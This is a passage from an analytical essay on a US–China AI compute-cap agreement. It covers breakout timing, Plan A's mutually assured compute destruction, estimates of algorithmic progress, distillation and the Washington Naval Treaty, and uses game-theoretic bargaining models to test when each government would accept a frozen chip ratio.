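A follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond. Gan's baseline follower does only as much research of its own as about 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even without copying. That is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months, so the agreement could never start at the baseline cost of inspection. At half that cost, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the agreement could start.

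Gan gives a formula for a follower that relies only on its own research. If it has a fraction *s* of the leader's compute and is *L* months of full-speed progress behind, a breakout at the start of the pause takes

T = (1/γ) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/√s] months,

where γ is ln 2/12, the monthly growth rate of research capacity. Setting *T* to 6.89 gives the smallest lead in models with which an agreement could start. Gan calculates this for followers with a quarter, half and all of the leader's compute, and the same formula gives the values for a proportional freeze and for a narrowing cap of 100 and 30 units.

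| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Smallest lead that allows an agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 percent (proportional freeze) | 2.9 months |
| 25 percent | 4.9 months |
| 30 percent (narrowing cap) | 5.4 months |
| 50 percent | 7.3 months |
| 100 percent (equal ceiling) | 11.6 months |

American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average. By these figures, the freeze and the narrowing cap could pass the test, the 50 percent cap would narrowly fail, and the equal ceiling would fail by a wide margin. The 50 percent cap could easily pass instead. Copying would make breakout faster than the formula assumes, and a cap that stopped stocks from growing would make it slower.

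But inequality also affects how tempted the follower is to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets half of the strategic control if they race. Suppose the leader instead expects 55 percent, perhaps because it has more chips. The follower's share falls to 45 percent, so pausing is worth 2.32 to it and racing 0.88. Its gain from the agreement drops from 1.5 to 1.44, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The critical window rises to 8.94 months, and the last month in which the agreement works falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader expects 60 percent, the agreement ends in month 2.9.

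A larger American lead in chips would give Washington more time to answer a Chinese breakout, but it could also leave Beijing with less to lose by attempting one. Gan doesn't model how a country's share of compute affects its share of control, so his results can't show which ratio is safest. They suggest that the most durable agreement would leave the follower with few chips but a large share of influence, which is hard to arrange when chips are a main source of influence.

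### Freezing chips and limiting factories

Gan's response window shrinks because compute keeps growing. If both countries froze their stocks of chips as well as their research, the follower in his example would need at least 12 months to catch up, whenever it started. Freezing stocks could therefore make a pause last longer, provided neither country added chips in secret.

Limits on chip production would make a freeze harder to break. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, including TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China. Under Plan A, inspectors at these factories would check that every new chip goes to a licensed data centre. Governments could use the same inspectors to enforce a production limit, which would make it harder for China to refill its stock and for the United States to buy more chips from Taiwan.

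Plan A itself lets the stock of compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares the extra chips to flammable material in the path of a fire. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway acceleration in AI research about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an acceleration that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040 it could take less than a day, and no government could count on responding in time.

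Forethought leans toward stopping the growth of compute first and slowly raising capabilities through better software. It argues that governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. This approach has two drawbacks. Software can leak, which led Plan A's designers to favour chips, and developers might rely on small models whose reasoning people cannot read instead of large ones that reason in plain language. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer.

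### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's remedy for breakout is *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country can destroy the other's chips. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and its chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If one country broke the agreement, the other could bomb the violator's data centres and stop sending messages to its chips.

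Plan A thus makes the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between rivals easy on purpose.

The threat works only if a government would carry it out. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. If China did nothing, both countries would keep their chips and race. Forethought expects governments to hesitate because the economic loss from destruction is certain and immediate. They would also have to destroy chip factories, or the cheating country could quickly replace its chips, and by the later years of the plan they would have to destroy most of the automated economy as well. China would carry out the threat only if it still believed a race would be catastrophic. Gan's threat to restart, by contrast, fails when a race looks too dangerous to join.

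A false alarm could also destroy the chips. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no comparable signal shows that a country has begun dangerously accelerating its AI research. Friedman adds that nuclear forces can be built to survive an attack, while these data centres would be deliberately exposed, so in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike or seize them first. Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could order the destruction without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but also the chance for a person to notice a mistake.

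The objection most relevant to relative gains comes from the author of the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might trigger the destruction even though nobody had cheated, because the United States would lose more. Grieco's formula shows when this would be attractive. Suppose destroying all the chips costs China 15 units and the United States 50. China's gain is *V* = −15 and the American gain is *W* = −50, so

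U = −15 − k(−50 + 15) = −15 + 35k.

With these invented losses, China would benefit on this measure if *k* were above 15/35, or about 0.43. American officials who expected such a choice would have good reason to refuse the plan, even if they trusted China not to build forbidden AI.

Triggering destruction would, however, put China further behind in compute. Plan A lets each country store some chips out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. In Forethought's account, by 2040 China would have 20 percent of the world's active compute and the United States 35 percent, but China would have only 8 percent of the stored chips and the United States 80 percent. Destruction would therefore cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. That could outweigh any advantage from having an economy less dependent on AI, especially if the attacks also destroyed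 China's chip factories. But the stored chips would also give the United States ten times as much compute as China for a breakout of its own.

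## Rivalry in what the cap leaves free: algorithms, talent, data and energy

A country that keeps to a cap on chips can still improve its AI through other inputs, such as algorithms, talent, data and energy. When a rule limits one input, companies put more effort into the others, which economists call substitution. The country that is stronger in those inputs can then gain on its rival even though neither has broken the agreement.

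### Effective compute under a freeze

A country's effective compute, *E*, is its physical compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*:

E = A × C.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective compute of those runs grows 15-fold a year, and hardware accounts for about 60 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Under a lasting freeze on hardware, all growth in effective compute would eventually have to come from algorithms.

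Suppose a proportional freeze holds the hardware ratio at 10:1 and both countries start with equally good algorithms. American algorithms then improve threefold a year and Chinese ones sixfold. After *t* years the American lead in effective compute is

10 × (3/6)ᵗ = 10/2ᵗ.

The lead disappears when 2ᵗ = 10, after ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3 years. The table shows how much that time depends on the growth rates and the cap.

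| Yearly improvement in algorithms (China, US) | Years to equality at 10:1 (proportional freeze) | Years to equality at 3.3:1 (narrowing cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold, 3-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4-fold, 3-fold | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold, 3-fold | Never | Never |

For the 3.3-year result to hold, China's algorithms would have to be ten times as efficient as American ones by then, and copying American algorithms could at best make them equally efficient. Copying would help more if China started behind. If its algorithms were a third as efficient as American ones, the American lead in effective compute would be 30:1, and copying could reduce it to 10:1 but no further.

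Recent history suggests a slower pace than in the first row. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, yet the gap between their models narrowed. If the American lead in effective compute had merely stayed constant while the hardware lead doubled over about two and a half years, Chinese algorithms would have gained on American ones by roughly a third each year, which is the pace in the second row. This calculation is crude because yearly spending is a poor measure of the chips a country holds, and Chinese firms also rented and smuggled chips.

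### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues published the widely used threefold figure in 2024, based on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year. It models capability as *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *b* is the quality of the algorithms, and *k* (unrelated to Grieco's) is the benefit from extra compute. The average *k* across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which gives a yearly factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate is very sensitive to *k*, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold depending on which Llama family is used.

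The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match a test score falls after someone first reaches it. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. The median reduction across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

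A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. The author removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The commenter's other objection, that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, is harder to rule out.

The 60-fold rate depends partly on copying, which helps less as the gap closes, so applying it to China and the threefold rate to the United States in the earlier example would wrongly imply equality in nine months.

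Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Faster progress would require inspectors to monitor smaller clusters sooner. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years at threefold progress a year, or in eight months at 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

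### Whether better algorithms need more chips

A cap on chips would matter less if researchers could find better algorithms with few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight chips.

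The compute needed to develop a typical algorithmic innovation is rising and might reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. China's 10 units of compute equal roughly 1.5 million H100s, so even a proportional freeze would leave it plenty for experiments of this size. But Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI, so the real requirements could be much higher.

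Larger stocks of compute may also make each idea more useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with an older design and found that its advantage grew with the size of the training run. By their extrapolation, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help most in large runs, so a proportional freeze would let the United States get more from the same published idea, while a training ceiling would remove that advantage. Epoch AI cautions that the experiments were tiny and that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

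Extra researchers might make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this with two models of AI research and got opposite answers. Researchers and compute replace each other easily in the first model but hardly at all in the second, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the leading AI models. If the second is right, China could not make up for a cap by hiring more researchers.

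A follower could also save compute by skipping experiments that the leader has already done. If Chinese companies did this, final training runs should take a larger share of their research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 23 percent for the Chinese company MiniMax and 10 percent for OpenAI. Those figures fit the prediction, but the share was only 12 percent at Z.ai, another Chinese company.

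### Researchers, data and copying

Both countries have many capable research teams. Rhodium Group counts 45 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 31 from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China lagged in talent because it lagged in compute. A lab with few chips runs fewer experiments, so its staff learn less, and ambitious researchers leave for labs with more chips.

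A cap would make researchers who can save compute more valuable in both countries. If Liang is right, it would also affect where they work. A narrowing cap that tripled China's stock would give Chinese researchers more reason to stay in China, so the country would gain researchers as well as chips. A proportional freeze would preserve more of the United States' appeal to them. However, Liang was explaining to investors why his company was behind, which gave him a reason to blame a shortage of chips.

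Better data can also replace compute. Epoch AI suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, better-chosen or artificially generated training data. American developers have more money to spend on data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. China may have an advantage in data from factories and machines, since its government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027. A cap would make both purchased and industrial data more valuable. It would also make artificial data scarcer, because developers need chips to generate it. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data among the factors that could slow AI progress, but they also cite work suggesting that better algorithms let developers get more from the data they already have.

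Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives a follower some of the benefit of the leader's chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of making distillation the core of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry denied this and said Americans had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

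These accusations come from interested parties, but there is also independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into mainstream industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is legal in itself, and it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

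A proportional freeze would make distillation more valuable to China, which could not add chips but could still learn from American models trained on ten times as many chips. Under a training ceiling, the best models in the two countries would probably become more alike, so China would have less to copy.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres equipped with American hardware, more than twice the projected American capacity. With Chinese chips, that figure falls to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts, because Huawei's main system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power.

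A cap on chips would lower the value of this advantage, because power stations are of no use to AI without chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, China's present 10 units need roughly 2 gigawatts. Even an equal ceiling of 100 units would need only about 21 gigawatts. Cheap power would still let China fill its quota with inefficient chips, and it would help China switch on new data centres quickly in a breakout.

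A compute cap would let the United States avoid a contest over energy that it might lose. An opinion article in The Brussels Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. It argues that Beijing has little reason to accept a cap just as its energy advantage is starting to matter.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

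Rivalry has shifted before when governments capped one kind of power. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they considered the minimum for defending Japan. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent because he expected to do worse without a treaty. The American economy was far larger, and Japan's navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would therefore have to cross an ocean without strong bases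 to fight Japan's smaller fleet close to its home waters. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a country could build. Navies soon built cruisers close to those limits. By the end of 1929 Japan had completed eight heavy cruisers and the United States only one. Japan also worked on submarines, long-range torpedoes and night fighting, all of which could help a smaller battle fleet against a larger one.

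In London in 1930, the three main naval powers extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan received about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese officers thought the government had betrayed the navy, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then asked for a common upper limit, the naval version of an equal ceiling, and walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 when the others refused. The limits expired at the end of that year. Unequal ratios were only part of the reason Japan left, since it had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and its armed forces had gained power over civilian politicians.

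The treaty is good evidence that a weaker country may accept a lower ratio if it expects a worse one without an agreement, and that competition then moves to whatever the agreement leaves out. It is a poorer guide to how a compute cap would work. Governments could count cruisers and eventually cap them, but they cannot count algorithms. Chips also help researchers find better algorithms, whereas battleships were no help in designing cruisers. And a rival can copy a model's abilities by querying it, which had no equivalent for cruisers. Japan also had the Pacific to protect it when it accepted a ratio of 5:3. A freeze at 10:1 would be much harsher on China, and it is difficult to think of a promise about AI that would give China similar protection.

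### The leader's complaint

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the real American advantage is total compute, because a country with ten times the chips can put about ten times as many AI workers into its economy. American officials who agree could object that a compute cap restricts the United States where it is strongest and leaves China free to compete where the gap is smaller. A proportional freeze would preserve the tenfold advantage in chips, but American companies could no longer extend it by outspending their rivals.

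The complaint is weakest on electricity, where the cap would hurt China more, and on data, where American companies could spend some of the money they had meant for chips. It is strongest on distillation, which lets China benefit from American chips without owning them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower AI development, tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to The Brussels Times. If Washington attached those last two conditions to a freeze, Beijing would have to accept fewer chips and also give up distillation, one of its best ways to make up for the shortage.

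## When each side would want the ratio frozen

A proportional freeze at 10:1 is worth more to a government that expects its position to get worse than to one that expects it to improve. If American officials think their lead will grow to 15:1 in three years, they have a reason to wait, and they keep that reason until they think the lead has stopped growing. Each government would therefore like to freeze the ratio when its own relative position is strongest, which is when the other's is weakest.

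As an invented example, suppose both governments expect the American lead to grow from 10:1 today to 15:1 in 2030, then shrink to 5:1 by 2036 as Chinese chip factories improve. Washington would most like a permanent freeze in 2030, and Beijing would rather wait until 2036. But Beijing might sign a temporary freeze today if it ended in the early 2030s, because the freeze would stop the American lead from widening and then expire once Chinese factories could narrow it. The two governments could therefore agree on the ratio but disagree about how long to keep it.

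### Four pairs of expectations

The two governments may also disagree about the future. Grieco's formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), can show how much this matters. Suppose *k* is 2 for both countries and the added safety from a freeze is worth *s* units to each. Suppose also that a ratio twice as bad as a government expected makes its rival's gain 3 units larger than its own.

If Beijing expects 5:1 and gets 10:1, the ratio is double what it expected. The difference in gains is 3 units, so *U* = *s* − 2 × 3 = *s* − 6. Washington loses less if it expects 15:1 and gets 10:1. That shortfall is 0.58 of a doubling, so the difference in gains is about 1.75 units and *U* = *s* − 3.5.

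| Ratio each expects without a freeze | How Washington sees a freeze at 10:1 | How Beijing sees it | Safety gain needed for both to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 15:1, Beijing 5:1 | Relative loss | Relative loss | More than 6 |
| Washington 5:1, Beijing 15:1 | Relative gain | Relative gain | None |
| Both 15:1 | Relative loss | Relative gain | More than 3.5 |
| Both 5:1 | Relative gain | Relative loss | More than 6 |

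In the first case, both governments are optimistic, and each thinks the freeze would take away a future advantage. The safety gain of 4 units used in earlier examples would satisfy Washington but not Beijing. Changing the ratio to 8.7:1 helps a little, because it makes the two perceived losses equal, and a safety gain of about 4.8 units would then be enough for both.

In the second case, both governments would sign even if the freeze made nobody safer, but their willingness may not survive negotiation. If Beijing seems eager to freeze the ratio, American officials may conclude that China has discouraging information about its own factories. They might then raise their forecast to 15:1 and lose interest in the freeze. Each government therefore has a reason to hide its pessimism.

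When both sides expect the ratio to change in the same way without a freeze, one side gains from a freeze what the other loses, and only the loser needs persuading. The side that gains could offer compensation, but the loser would have to trust it to keep providing that compensation.

### Why a rising power's promise is not enough

If both governments expect a 5:1 ratio, China might ask the United States to skip the freeze and instead accept China's promise not to exploit its future strength. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why such a promise is hard to believe. China would make the promise while relatively weak but would have to keep it after becoming stronger, when it could demand better terms.

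In Powell's model of preventive war, two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p* and a later one with probability *p* + Δ. War destroys a share *d* of the benefits. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) in each period. If it waits, it will later have to concede what the rising state could win by fighting, which leaves it 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*). When the states care enough about the future, the declining state fights if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

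Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 20 percent of the benefits, the declining state attacks only if the rising state's chance of winning is set to increase by more than 25 percentage points. Under Hirshleifer's ratio formula with *m* = 1, a fall in the American lead from 10:1 to 5:1 raises China's chance of winning by only about 8 points. The United States would therefore attack only if war destroyed less than 7 percent of the benefits, and it is hard to imagine a war between nuclear powers destroying so little.

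A decisive capability could make the shift in power much larger. Powell shows that bargaining becomes harder when a small concession causes a jump in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass that protects its territory. If a few more units of compute raised China's chance of winning a war by 50 percentage points, the United States would attack unless war destroyed at least a third of the benefits.

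Powell's argument also applies to less violent uses of power. Washington can tighten export controls now to slow a shift in power that it fears, though American firms would lose sales. The rising side has reason to avoid a confrontation while it grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard models predict this patience, but they point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway.

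A government may also misjudge whether its rival is rising. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes earlier work by Debs and Monteiro, which explains the 2003 Iraq War partly by American uncertainty about a nuclear programme that did not exist. Chinese secrecy about chips could cause a similar mistake. In his CSIS report, Barath Harithas expects China to conceal both its weaknesses and its strengths, so Washington might discover a major advance only one or two years later.

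A freeze stops the shift in chip stocks, which seems to solve Powell's problem, but it does not stop factories from improving. A country that could double its stock within a year is in a strong position to demand new terms, and the shrinking response window adds to the pressure to renegotiate. Friedman points out that inspectors can detect a violation but cannot give either state a reason to keep the agreement as relative power changes.

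### A ratio that adjusts

Negotiators could instead write the expected shift into the agreement. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) extends the usual model by letting states bargain over military resources as well as territory. The rising state can then give up enough resources today to keep its future strength within limits its rival accepts. In the paper's basic model, this always prevents war, however large or fast the shift would have been.

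His main naval example is Britain and the United States before the Washington Naval Treaty. Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States had a stronger economy and planned a navy "second to none". The Americans nevertheless agreed to accept limits and destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. They accepted a freeze before reaching their peak, so a rising country does not always hold out for the best date.

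AI chips are harder to give up than battleships because they also earn money. Chadefaux finds that bargaining can fail when the same resource provides both wealth and power, especially if the rising state cares less about the future than its rival. He suggests that China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A compute cap could require this kind of sacrifice.

If both governments expect a ratio of 5:1 without an agreement, a schedule could gradually lower the permitted ratio from 10:1 to about 7:1. That would roughly halve China's perceived loss and still leave the United States better off than it expected to be with no deal. Small steps would also help with the problem Powell describes, since he finds that the dangerous shifts are the large, rapid ones.

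A fixed schedule wouldn't help when Washington expects 15:1 and Beijing expects 5:1, because they disagree about which way the ratio should move. Tying the ratio to later evidence might work better. For example, independent monitors could estimate the ratio that the two countries' chip supplies would have produced without a cap, and the agreement could move the permitted ratio halfway toward that estimate on a logarithmic scale. Washington would then expect the permitted ratio to rise to about 12:1, and Beijing would expect a fall to about 7:1. Each would expect half its original loss, so the safety gain needed for both to accept would drop from 6 units to 3.

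The clause works like a bet that each government expects to win, and both would try to influence the result. China would have a reason to build more chip factories, which would increase its breakout capacity. The United States could tighten controls on chipmaking machines to hold down China's output. Monitors would also struggle to estimate what each country would have bought without the freeze. The clause could make the agreement easier to sign but cause a serious quarrel later, when the result was going against one government.

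### What the chip forecasts imply

The most detailed forecast favours the American expectation of a growing lead. Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis written soon after Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, compares the output of Nvidia and Huawei by multiplying the number of chips by their advertised performance:

| Year | Huawei chips in the high scenario | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
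|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5 percent |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4 percent |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2 percent |

McGuire projects that Huawei's share will fall even if its production grows fivefold, because he expects Nvidia's chips to improve much faster. In his middle scenario, which halves Huawei's production, the company's share falls to 1 percent by 2027.

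These percentages describe new production, not the ratio between national stocks, but they can be roughly converted for 2026. McGuire treats 3 million H200s as about 9 percent of Nvidia's output that year, so Nvidia's total output is worth about 220 of the units used here and Huawei's about 9. If American buyers took 150 units and China added only Huawei's chips, the American stock would grow from 100 to 250 and the Chinese stock from 10 to 19, moving the ratio from 10:1 to about 13:1.

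But McGuire also calculates that if China received those 3 million H200s, which are worth 20 units, the ratio would be 250 to 39, or 6.4:1. One American policy decision could therefore move the expected ratio most of the way from one forecast in the first case to the other. Very few H200s reached mainland China in 2026, so the first calculation is probably closer to what happened, although it leaves out smuggling and chips rented abroad.

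McGuire openly argues for keeping export controls, and a forecast that Huawei will fall further behind supports his case that they are working. But he chose high production figures for Huawei, which make his conclusion harder to reach. He also left out other chipmakers on both sides, and including them would widen the gap. By his estimates for 2025, Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's total, while chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, could add 12 percent to Huawei's.

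Part of his evidence is the chip plan through 2028 that Huawei published in September 2025. According to McGuire, the company's two new chips for 2026 have less processing power than its best chip of 2025, and its first chip to outperform the H200 is due only at the end of 2027. He suspects that Chinese factories are struggling to make advanced chips in large numbers. A company trying to win customers would not normally advertise weaker new chips, so the plan is good evidence of trouble. But Harithas thinks China may set modest public targets to avoid provoking stronger controls.

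Harithas's older forecast is very different. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million (4.8 million elsewhere in his report), a ratio of roughly 3:1. He didn't adjust for the chips' computing power, and he left out smuggled chips. He expected China's strategy of concentrating its chips to stop working once a single model needed millions of them. But he also relayed reports that Huawei hoped to master a more advanced chipmaking process by 2026 and use it for mass production in 2027, while McGuire assumes that export controls will keep Chinese factories on the older one.

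### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the expected American lead depends almost entirely on American policy. In its first scenario, Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts off China's access to chips in foreign data centres and restricts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

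Anthropic also argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, which is close to an argument for waiting until that lead peaks. A company that believes a lead of one to two years is within reach has little reason to want today's ratio frozen before the United States gets there.

The paper's evidence on compute gives less reason to wait. One study it cites estimates that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If that is the best ratio Washington can expect, it would lose very little by accepting a freeze at 10:1. In the earlier calculation, a safety gain of less than 1 unit would make up for the loss. Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures match McGuire's high scenario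 and also come from comparing the two companies' plans, so they do not look like independent support.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls it recommends. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, Feith similarly warns that the American lead will last only if the United States and its allies protect it. People who want stricter controls have reason to describe that lead as large but in danger. Other companies may gain from making China look close behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned Congress in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could cause the United States to fall behind Chinese firms.

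These interests do not make the forecasts wrong, but they help to explain why American officials can find respectable support for either expectation.

### Does Beijing expect to fall behind?

Plan A depends on Beijing wanting a deal. In the scenario, the United States has a large lead in models and compute by 2029, and China agrees to limits partly because the lead would otherwise keep growing. *AI 2040* describes itself as a recommendation and not a prediction, but its case for Chinese consent still depends on a prediction about what Beijing will believe.

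The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes that prediction. Its author is unsure whether the American lead in models, which he puts at about eight months, will grow, and whether a lead that size would bring dominance. Even if it would, Beijing might not see the danger in time. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, so its leaders are not used to thinking that only an intrusive treaty can save them from decline. Rhodium Group also warns that judging the contest by chips, models and cloud services overstates the American position and overlooks areas where China could gain.

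One of Plan A's authors conceded to a critic that the argument for Chinese consent would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he argued that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal, because the side falling behind has more reason to want one. The critic accepted this point.

The reply is right about who would ask for a deal, but the other side must agree too. If both governments expect China to fall behind, Beijing wants the freeze and Washington would have to forgo a larger lead. If both expect China to catch up, the roles reverse. The side that expects to gain ground will agree only if it values the added safety more than the advantage it would give up. The reply also does not cover the case where each government thinks the other is falling behind.

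Chinese statements about export controls conflict. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories fear falling further behind for lack of chips, while the claim that the controls are futile comes mainly from officials and state media. Executives have an interest in getting more chips, and officials in persuading Washington to abandon the controls, so neither group's statements are a reliable guide to what Beijing privately expects.

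Beijing's import decisions are better evidence, because refusing chips means giving up computing power. When China blocked the weaker H20, McGuire thought this was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better American chips, and much less likely a sign that Beijing overestimated its own chip industry. Yet Beijing later kept out most of the better H200s too. If it did so mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers, as seems likely, it probably expects them to catch up eventually.

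Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of this kind, which some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, the plan is to use smuggling and borrowed technology to keep its models one or two years behind instead of four or five, and to rely on its strength in applying AI. This is an outsider's account of Chinese thinking, but it fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through the economy.

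If this account is right, Beijing expects to be behind for years but not permanently. It would have good reason to refuse a permanent freeze at 10:1, even if it believed McGuire's forecast for 2027. It could much more easily accept a freeze that ended within ten years, but that would restrain the United States during its strongest years and leave China free to grow just as its factories caught up.

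## Third states and the counting of allies

A state that loses ground to its partner in a deal can still gain ground on other states, a point Duncan Snidal developed in his 1991 paper. If there are only two states and both care only about relative gains, every deal between them is zero-sum, because one can improve its position only at the other's expense. With more states of similar size, a deal also moves both partners ahead of the states outside it. A state that refuses the deal gives up that advantage, and it falls behind the others if they are making deals among themselves.

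### How the number of states changes the answer

In a simple version of the argument, a state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all other states. If there are *n* states, and the deal brings this state *V*, its partner *W* and outsiders nothing, the deal is worth

V − W/(n − 1).

Under the narrowing cap, the United States gains 4 and China gains 7. With only two states, the cap is worth 4 − 7 = −3 to the United States, which refuses. If there is a third state of similar size that gains nothing, the others' average gain falls to 3.5, so the cap is worth 0.5 to the United States, which accepts. It still loses 3 units relative to China but gains 4 relative to the third state.

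A compute cap differs from an ordinary trade deal because outsiders also benefit if it prevents an AI disaster. Suppose all *n* states get the 4 units of safety, and only China gets 3 more from its extra chips. The cap is then worth −3/(*n* − 1) to a United States that cares only about relative gains.

| Number of similar states | Value to the US if outsiders gain nothing | Value to the US if everyone gains the safety |
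|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 3.2 | −0.33 |

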